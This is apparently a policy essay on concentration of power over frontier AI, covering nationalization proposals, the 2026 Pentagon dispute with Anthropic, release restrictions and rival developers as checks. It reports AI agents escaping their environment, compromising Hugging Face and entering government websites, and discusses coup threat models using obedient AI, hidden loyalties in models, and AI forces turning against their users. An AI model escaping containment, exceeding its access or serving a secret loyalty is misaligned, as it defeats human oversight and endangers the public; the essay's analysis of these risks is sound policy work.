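Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who continues to work there despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. People outside the companies can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to make the technology sound valuable before a stock market listing. Either way, Ackerman doesn't think outsiders should have to trust the people who issue the warnings.

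He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. As he describes it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than about $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is too harsh, because the threshold only determines when regulators can block a model, and other laws still cover smaller harms. But he has a point that a company shouldn't have so much influence over the rules meant to restrain it.

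Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, partly because France had paid owners generously when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) answered that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, in which the people must prevail over the companies, and suggests the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the means.

The Defense Production Act no longer allows expropriation, and even if Congress passed a new law allowing it, the Constitution would require compensation. This requirement doesn't defeat the case for public ownership, but it makes public ownership much more expensive. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes a cheaper route, in which the government would step in only after the companies had failed. It argues that they could fail because frontier models are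 expensive to train and lose their value within months.

The economist Anthony Annett also makes an economic case for public ownership of AI, or at least a large public shareholding, in *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast from the Singaporean bank DBS. His argument is partly about fairness. If AI replaces a great deal of human work, much of the income may go to whoever owns the AI.

Ackerman also worries that AI companies are becoming embedded in what he calls the Security State. Nationalization could make this worse by putting their systems directly under the president. His best answer would be that voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company, which is a good answer as long as elections still work.

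### Bostrom's alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which AGI development would stay in private companies and anyone in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal oversight than usual, and the host government would regulate them but promise not to seize them. He thinks the current situation already resembles this model in some ways.

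He first argues against nationalization on the grounds that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He then compares such a project with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Global share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96. Nationalization is more unequal by this measure, but both figures are extremely high, and comparing them this way assumes that wealth is a fair way to distribute influence.

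Bostrom also doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Truman didn't know about it while he was vice president. If a private company develops AGI and the government regulates it, each can block the other, and the company is subject to ordinary law in ways a secret military project may not be.

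He expects AGI companies to be more tempting to seize than defence contractors because they could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for lost jobs. He therefore suggests several ways to protect them:

- Wealthy and powerful people could own shares, which would give them a reason to oppose a seizure.
- Treaties and foreign holding companies could make expropriation legally harder.
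- Companies could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, beyond the government's reach.
- Foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys to American data centres. If too few of them sent regular approval, the data centres would shut down.

The last two defences, moving weights and chips abroad and letting other countries switch off American data centres, need the cooperation of the government they are meant to restrain. If Redwood is right about export controls, a president could block the first, and Congress would be very unlikely to allow the second. Shareholders, who would lose money from a seizure, are a more realistic defence, but they might also lose money from strict safety rules and could use the same influence to oppose both.

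The model doesn't prevent insider capture either. In Bostrom's example, founders might hold special shares with 1,000 votes each. That would make it hard for a government or other shareholders to take over the company, but also hard for anyone to remove a dangerous chief executive.

Bostrom is undecided between one AGI company and several. Competition usually benefits customers, but a single developer could pause to work on safety without being overtaken by a rival. He notes that a government that wanted only one developer could ban unlicensed AGI development and then license only one company. This is the use of licensing that critics fear. The company would remain privately owned, but the officials who gave it a monopoly could take that monopoly away.

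### From nationalization to an executive coup

Even complete public ownership is very different from a coup. Britain nationalized its coal mines and railways in the 1940s, and France nationalized many banks and industrial companies in 1982. Both countries continued to hold free elections, and later governments privatized most of these industries. But none of these industries could have replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs.

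To use a nationalized AI developer for an executive coup, a president would still have to take several further steps:

1. Gain personal command of it. A national laboratory would normally answer to a government department, with Congress controlling its budget. The president would have to replace its leaders with loyalists and keep inspectors away.
2. Obtain AI that obeys the president even when an order is illegal, and keep the best systems away from anyone who might resist.
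3. Put that AI into jobs where people could otherwise refuse to help, such as those of soldiers, police officers and prosecutors.
4. Use it to remove the remaining checks, for instance by spying on opponents, manipulating an election or ignoring the courts.

Nationalization makes the first two steps easier but isn't necessary for the third, because a president could buy the AI from a private company. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that even elected leaders could use AI surveillance and law enforcement to entrench themselves.

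Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that presidents have gained power before, but human limitations constrained them. A president can't read every file or supervise every official, and officials can delay or leak an order. AI could do the work without delays or leaks. A president's willingness to obey the Supreme Court, as Truman did, would then matter even more, because a president with an obedient AI workforce would have fewer people to insist on it.

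*AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government that nationalized every developer could not follow the second recommendation, even if the companies kept separate names and staff, because it would own them all.

### How likely each route is

The November 2026 estimates in Forethought's newsletter are an attempt to quantify these routes. nonplus gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The chance would be lower without these assumptions. For example, if there were a 50% chance that both were true, this scenario would add about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

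Most of the 23% involves a head of government, while company leaders acting without one account for about 8 percentage points. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company.

These estimates are wide ranges based largely on personal judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the exact percentages, and it fits the legal evidence, since a government has powers over companies that companies don't have over it.

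American licensing would have little effect on whether a foreign autocracy pulls ahead in AI, unless it slowed American developers down. It matters more for an alliance between a president and a company, which needs only one willing developer with good enough AI. A president with discretion over licences could offer favourable licensing decisions in return for AI that obeyed presidential orders, without needing to nationalize the company.

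## What happened in the United States in 2026

No American law required a licence to develop or release frontier AI in 2026, yet by late June Anthropic and OpenAI each had new models that they could not sell freely until officials agreed. The government did not nationalize a frontier developer, and nobody used AI to seize power. But the year's events show how a government with broad legal powers treated a few important companies, and what happened when one of them refused its terms.

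### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The agreement let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

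In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He said this was because no company should have a veto over military operations. That principle is reasonable, but it leaves the law as the only limit, and Anthropic had complained that the law was out of date.

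Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told him the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He said that if Anthropic did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

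On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

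Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, covering classified systems. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth's January order required new contracts of this kind to allow any lawful use.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws that let it exclude a supplier whose products an enemy might sabotage or subvert. Congress passed the first in 2010 and the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Different courts hear challenges under each law, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California over the 2010 law and one in the federal appeals court in Washington over the 2018 law.

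The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the 2010 law. That law covers national security systems and does not let the government ban contractors from unrelated business. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. Lin also cited government conduct that didn't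 fit a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, and in April federal agencies began arranging to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The Washington court, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

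That fear is more plausible than the idea of a remote off switch, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and could teach one to refuse. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before using it, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she thought Congress wrote the law with hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggested a different reading.

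Thayer (2026), defending the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that companies may criticise the government. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses. His argument supports choosing another supplier, but not making a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic illegal.

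On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had overturned pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work under the 2018 law, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

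### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April was part of the motivation for an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a process for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities before their release. It has three stages:

1. The NSA tests a model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
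2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer may then release the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.

The stated aim was to balance innovation and national security. Press reports described the 30 days as time for officials to find and fix vulnerabilities. Trump had shelved an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, over worries about innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was shortened.

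The order cites no statute that would let the government compel developers to take part. It calls the process voluntary, and section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Still, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the order laid the foundations for a mandatory system, because regulators cannot run one without a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous. It also argued that the benchmark was a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided.

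Other critics doubted that the government could do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for setting up the tests. It also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway.

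### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department acted against a developer that hadn't waited. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and customers could not use them again until 1 July.

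Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and they feared it could give unauthorised users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official told reporters that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that officials wanted to block the model for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they had no direct power to block it.

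The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell one company, privately and without warning, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with this one:

- The letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to every foreign national and did not identify any military-intelligence use.
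- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it involves a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model weights or the code.
- In 2016 the department itself explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

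The department's best reply is that a foreign company can train its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though an expert can reverse engineer it with enough effort, so the possibility of copying has not usually been enough for the rules to apply. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the models were back on sale a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

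Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon made the administration's motive hard to judge. A serious jailbreak of a powerful hacking model is a good reason to act quickly, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. But officials published no test result or threshold that would let outsiders judge whether the decision was made for safety or to punish Anthropic.

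### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was the next company to finish a strong model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone but had limited access at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

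OpenAI described a request, not a legal order, so it had nothing to challenge in court. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thinks the episode settled whether officials had singled out Anthropic or adopted a policy for the whole industry. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is likely, although OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products.

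In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but declined to publish it. It was still refusing in November, according to The Information. Some secrecy makes sense, since a public benchmark for hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train for the test. The case for withholding the deadlines, the appeals procedure and the criteria for choosing trusted partners seems much weaker.

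In an example from the Center for American Progress, secrecy would allow the administration to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without anyone outside knowing. There is no evidence that anything like this happened, but it would give one party exclusive access to the strongest AI without changing who owned the developer or how many developers there were.

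### The pledge of 29 September

In September, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had entered websites belonging to two US government bodies, and the Australian prime minister revealed that another had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of commitments at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for them to monitor their models, adopt stronger internal controls and hire independent auditors.

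The pledge has no legal force. Trump called it "a form of protection" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "consequences" for any company that broke it but did not say what they would be. Görgen objects that companies that had just lost control of their own agents won the right to police themselves. The accord leaves room for federal legislation later, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

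The pledge gave officials no new control over the companies. It is more relevant to the risk from insiders, since the auditors' reports go to each company's own board. It also showed how much depended on personal relations with the president. In February Trump had called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". On 27 September, two days after the appeals court ruled against the company, Amodei had dinner alone with Trump.

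### Control without ownership

For 19 days, the US government decided whether Anthropic could sell its best models, and for nearly two weeks it influenced who could use OpenAI's. Those are important decisions for any company, so the events had something in common with soft nationalization. But both restrictions were temporary, and the companies still chose what to train, whom to hire and how to spend their money.

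The episode was not government capture either, because officials stopped people from using Anthropic's models but did not take command of them, and Anthropic kept the weights. The Pentagon tried to get a version of Claude without contractual limits and failed. Judge Lin found that the government had broken the law to punish a developer, which is serious but different from taking over the developer's systems.

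The events of 2026 provide evidence about what governments can do when there are few AI developers. They can't show whether licensing reduces the number of developers, because the United States had no licensing law and the informal system was only months old.

### What the number of developers changed

Critics of licensing can point to the letter of 12 June. Three companies were clearly in the lead, and that single letter took the best models of one of them off the market. From 26 June to 1 July, the newest models of two of the three were restricted at the same time.

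But Commerce could have sent that letter even if there had been many developers. It can send an "is informed" letter to any company that exports something, and sending ten takes little more effort than sending one. The two supply-chain laws also apply however many suppliers there are. After the government made an example of Anthropic, it didn't have to restrict OpenAI by law, and the example might have influenced nine companies as easily as one.

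Having few developers probably made it easier for senior officials to deal with each one personally. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of interventions aimed at particular companies, with few published standards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Anthropic. Amazon took its safety concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House chief of staff helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Even with so few companies involved, Bessent clashed with the national cyber director over who should be in charge.

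The Pentagon dispute is evidence that having more developers does not always increase resistance. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because other companies were willing to supply him. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said some users preferred OpenAI's newer models to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either.

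Hegseth's ultimatum shows how the number of suppliers affects a government's options. Blacklisting a supplier makes sense when it can be replaced. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, a blacklist would have hurt the Pentagon more than Anthropic, and Hegseth would have had to compromise or try to compel the company under the DPA. A lone developer can bargain harder, but the government also has more reason to coerce it. With several developers, the government can buy from the one that demands the least.

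Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. He was worried that a supplier could fall behind its competitors. Buying from several suppliers also limits the damage if an executive has planted a secret loyalty in one company's model. But the state can then more easily ignore a supplier that objects to something dangerous, so company leaders have less power to restrain it.

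Anthropic's refusal might have had more effect if its rivals had joined it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI had already signed its own deal. If competition law allowed it, three companies could agree on common limits more easily than ten, so a small number of developers might be better at this kind of resistance.

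Anthropic's refusal still kept its two restrictions in place. The company could also argue its case in public and in court, which Qwest could not easily do when it refused the NSA's secret request for call records. The punishment didn't ruin Anthropic, which by late September was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation above $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have given in.

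### Shared control by the White House and the leading firms

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order could make the government and the companies partners who together decide who gets advanced AI.

The argument starts from a gap in the order, which sets no date by which the public must get a model. The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although many reports described it as a review before public release. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access can last. The government and a developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

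The scheme is voluntary, so it works only if companies want to join, and Just Security argues that the leading ones have good reasons to. They have invested enormous sums and want protection from anything that would erode their position. As trusted partners, they could borrow the government's authority while keeping competitors out. They would also help write the rules, since the order tells officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Companies confident of their influence in Washington might prefer the voluntary scheme to a clear law, because they could gain more by shaping officials' decisions. Smaller companies would have to seek favour. Within a day of the order, one law firm was advising companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status.

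In this account, the White House gains a "chokepoint" where it can control access to something valuable, reward its allies and punish its enemies. The government and the leading firms both become more powerful, and everyone else depends on them.

Some of the year's events fit this argument well. On the day of the order, OpenAI published a policy paper that also implied a network of approved partners. In July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began meeting to plan their own standards body. In September, the largest companies signed a pledge that left them in charge of their own audits. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to partners whose names the government knew.

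Other events fit it badly. Anthropic suffered most, though it was already a leader and had long argued for regulation. Altman had wanted to launch GPT-5.6 openly rather than to a privileged circle, and the limited preview lasted less than two weeks. Just Security also expected the scheme to depend on the industry's willing cooperation, but the letter of 12 June gave companies a reason to cooperate even if they didn't want to. The leading firms looked more like companies trying to stay in favour than equal partners.

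Just Security's concern applies even if the number of developers never changes. If developers sell their best models only to customers that the White House accepts, an outsider who cannot use those models is no better off with ten developers than with three. A licence that limits who may use a model could therefore concentrate power more than one that limits who may build it.

### The case for a power to block releases

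Many critics of the administration's methods still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, and notes that Anthropic itself had asked for the government to have this kind of power. It says the administration created the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release, without formal testing or agreed thresholds, under a law Congress wrote for another purpose.

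The Brennan Center also wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt releases while hospitals, banks and utilities fix their software. It wants Congress to set testing standards, and notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only if it disclosed the restriction and the courts could review it. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. These conditions would apply whichever law the president used, which matters because the administration used export controls when it had no licensing power.

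Under such a law, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to prove, and a judge could have asked to see the evidence about the jailbreak. As Loesel warned, later presidents would inherit the power. But Trump withdrew one company's models and delayed another's without a licensing law, which weakens the argument that refusing to pass one keeps that power out of a president's hands.

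## Whether rival developers keep one another in check

When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Much of the case for having several frontier developers assumes that rivals would behave differently in a real emergency, and that if someone captured one developer, the others would expose the plot or help defeat it. To do that, they would need AI good enough to be useful, independence from whoever was behind the capture, and a reason to get involved.

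### What a rival could do

A rival can test a captured developer's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The models were already on sale, and neither company saw the other's training data. Tests like these can show that a model flatters its users or helps with crimes, but they would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty to an executive.

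Amazon sells its own AI models, and its warning about a jailbreak in June 2026 helped persuade the government to act against Anthropic's best models. Competitors have a commercial reason to look hard for each other's faults, but also to exaggerate them, so officials have to be able to check these claims.

Rival developers also give the state other places to buy AI. Armed forces that suspect a developer can cut it off only if another company's AI can do the work, and switching can take months, which could give executives planning a coup considerable time to act. In September 2026, Vincent reported that the Pentagon was poised to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after President Trump's order. Even then, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

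An employee who notices something wrong can take a job with a rival, which would have the expertise to understand the evidence and a reason to publicise it. But if obedient AI systems do most of a company's work, employees who leave may not know enough to expose a planned coup.

Finally, a rival can help fight off an attack. If someone uses a captured model to try to break into government computers, another developer's AI can look for the same weaknesses and fix them first. This takes a lot of computing power as well as a good model, because the defenders have to protect every important system, while the attacker can choose one.

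Rivals have a selfish reason to do all this, since an executive who took over the country would probably ruin or absorb them. But each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. The executive could also promise to leave them alone if they stayed quiet, much as Montesinos paid Peru's television channels for their silence.

### Staying close to the leader

A rival is a much less useful check if its AI is far worse than the captured developer's. In June 2026, Ajeya Cotra warned in Planned Obsolescence about a lead of a few months. Her warning applies from around what she calls AI research parity, when removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing all the people.

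As a hypothetical example, suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next and both follow the same path. The gap between their AIs is the progress the leader has made in the past three months. If AI makes research ten times faster, that gap grows to thirty months of progress at the old pace, even though the follower still reaches each point three months after the leader.

In December 2026, a company that had only the models of June 2024, thirty months earlier, would be little help against someone with the best models available. To stay as close in capability as before, the follower would have to be within about nine days of the leader.

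Cotra gives no figure for the speed-up but says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI progress becomes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is already integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming. But research also needs experiments, which use chips and take time, so AI that writes code ten times faster may not make research ten times faster.

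The illustration also leaves out ways to catch up. A follower can hire the leader's staff, copy its published methods or use its models if they are on sale. But *AI-enabled coups* suggests that the leader could extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging its competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

If Cotra is right, the leading developer's lead over the second matters more than the number of developers, and one close rival could be a better check than nine distant ones. Having more developers makes a close rival more likely, but the open-weight developers already trail by months and would be among the first to fall too far behind to act as a check.

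### Independence from each other and the government

A close rival can't keep a developer in check if the same person controls both companies, or if both depend on the person the rival would have to accuse. The leading American developers share a very important customer, the Pentagon. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use AI in national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for records of the military's dealings with the same four companies. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the records reveal an "intimate relationship".

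Anthropic's refusal showed that the Pentagon doesn't control these companies, but those competing for its contracts have a reason not to accuse it of anything. Rivals are therefore a better check on a rogue company executive than on a president. Close ties to the government could even help against an executive, because a company that suspected one would know whom to call.

Chinese developers are independent of the US government, but Americans would have good reason to be suspicious if one of them announced that it had found a plot in Washington.

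Independent ownership also does little good if developers make the same mistakes. Cotra worries that companies everywhere will train AI in broadly similar ways. If the AI systems that run the American and Chinese armed forces both turned against their users, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even though the countries are rivals.

### Evidence from divided armies

Rulers who fear their own armies have long tried a similar strategy called counterbalancing, in which they keep several independent armed forces so that none can seize power alone. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies the practice, said in an interview with her employer, Hamilton College, that the extra forces must report to the government separately from the army and have access to the places plotters would try to seize.

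De Bruin's data cover 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, as De Bruin (2021), in *Mapping coercive institutions*, describes. The main findings appeared earlier, in De Bruin (2018), *Preventing Coups d’état*:

- Coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.
- Those rulers don't face fewer attempts. In the year after a ruler creates a new security force, the odds of a coup attempt go up.

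Her explanation for the first finding is that some soldiers have a reason to resist a coup. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect a new regime to disband or demote them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book, says she examined sixteen coup attempts, four of which succeeded. The threat of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across separate forces. Rival AI companies would have a similar motive to resist if they expected to lose everything under the new ruler.

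The second finding is harder to interpret. New forces may anger the army and provoke a coup, but rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create new forces. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't separate the two explanations with her data. The type of force may matter. Coup attempts were more common after rulers created militias or intelligence services, while presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant effect. Sierra Leone's Siaka Stevens and Cuba's Fidel Castro built up paramilitary police and kept power. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

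Other research is less encouraging. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that such measures gave rulers more time but did not make officers generally less inclined to attempt coups. Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, praised De Bruin's book as the most comprehensive account so far. But his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing, and he asked whether her result on coup success would hold with other measures of it.

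Resistance can also make a coup bloodier. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 grew into a civil war. De Bruin finds that such escalation is more likely where an armed counterweight exists. A fight between two developers' AI systems over control of power grids or weapons could do more damage than a quick surrender, although the surrender might be permanent.

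Elite units meant to protect a government sometimes try to seize power themselves. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) describes how Niger's presidential guard led the 2023 coup. In Benin, members of an elite special forces unit attempted a coup in December 2025, but loyal troops defeated them within hours, with help from Nigerian airstrikes. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes blame governments and foreign partners that strengthened elite units without strengthening civilian oversight. A government that gave a few trusted AI developers the best chips and access to its secrets could make the same mistake.

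If these findings carry over to AI, close rivals would make a takeover less likely to succeed but wouldn't stop people from trying. A new rival might even provoke an attempt by an executive who, like the one in Kastner's scenario, feared losing his position.

Armies are an imperfect comparison, though. A small guard with ordinary rifles can hold a palace for a few hours while help arrives, but a developer with much weaker AI may not be able to delay a stronger one. Rivals may also not discover an AI's secret loyalty until it is too late to respond, whereas soldiers can see tanks in the street.

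Counterbalancing is also meant to protect rulers, so it isn't designed to stop a ruler from seizing power. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin told Duck of Minerva that her book is about traditional military coups, not coups by sitting leaders, and about countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Her findings are therefore more relevant to a plot by an AI company's executives than to one by a president.

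### Less time for safety

Close rivalry leaves developers less time to be careful. A company three months ahead can spend up to three months on extra safety work before anyone overtakes it, but with the nine-day lead from the earlier illustration, it would have only nine days. Cotra would like several companies to stay level, but she thinks this would reduce the time available to keep AI under control and would be hard to arrange anyway.

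The companies' staff describe the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

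Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, Pachocki believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer".

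Blaming competitors is convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down, but companies sometimes slow down despite the competition. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development without waiting for its rivals. But the pause was partial and came after an accident, and safety work that prevents a first accident is easier to postpone.

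Competition can also encourage safety if customers want safer systems and can identify them. Forethought doesn't know whether this effect outweighs the pressure to cut corners, but expects that regulation could reduce that pressure. Licensing could help by requiring every developer to test for the same length of time, which would give close rivals more time for safety without changing who is ahead. But foreign developers may not wait, and the licensing authority would gain power over every domestic developer at once.

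If the only goal is to prevent capture, close rivals are clearly better than a runaway leader. But a leader with time to spare might be better for preventing accidents, provided it spends that time on safety and not on getting further ahead.

### Buying military AI from several vendors

If licensing leaves only a few developers, the government can still try to preserve checks among them by buying from several. *AI-enabled coups* recommends using several suppliers, including for the AI that designs military systems. Buying drones from several manufacturers isn't enough, because the manufacturers might all design them with the same developer's AI.

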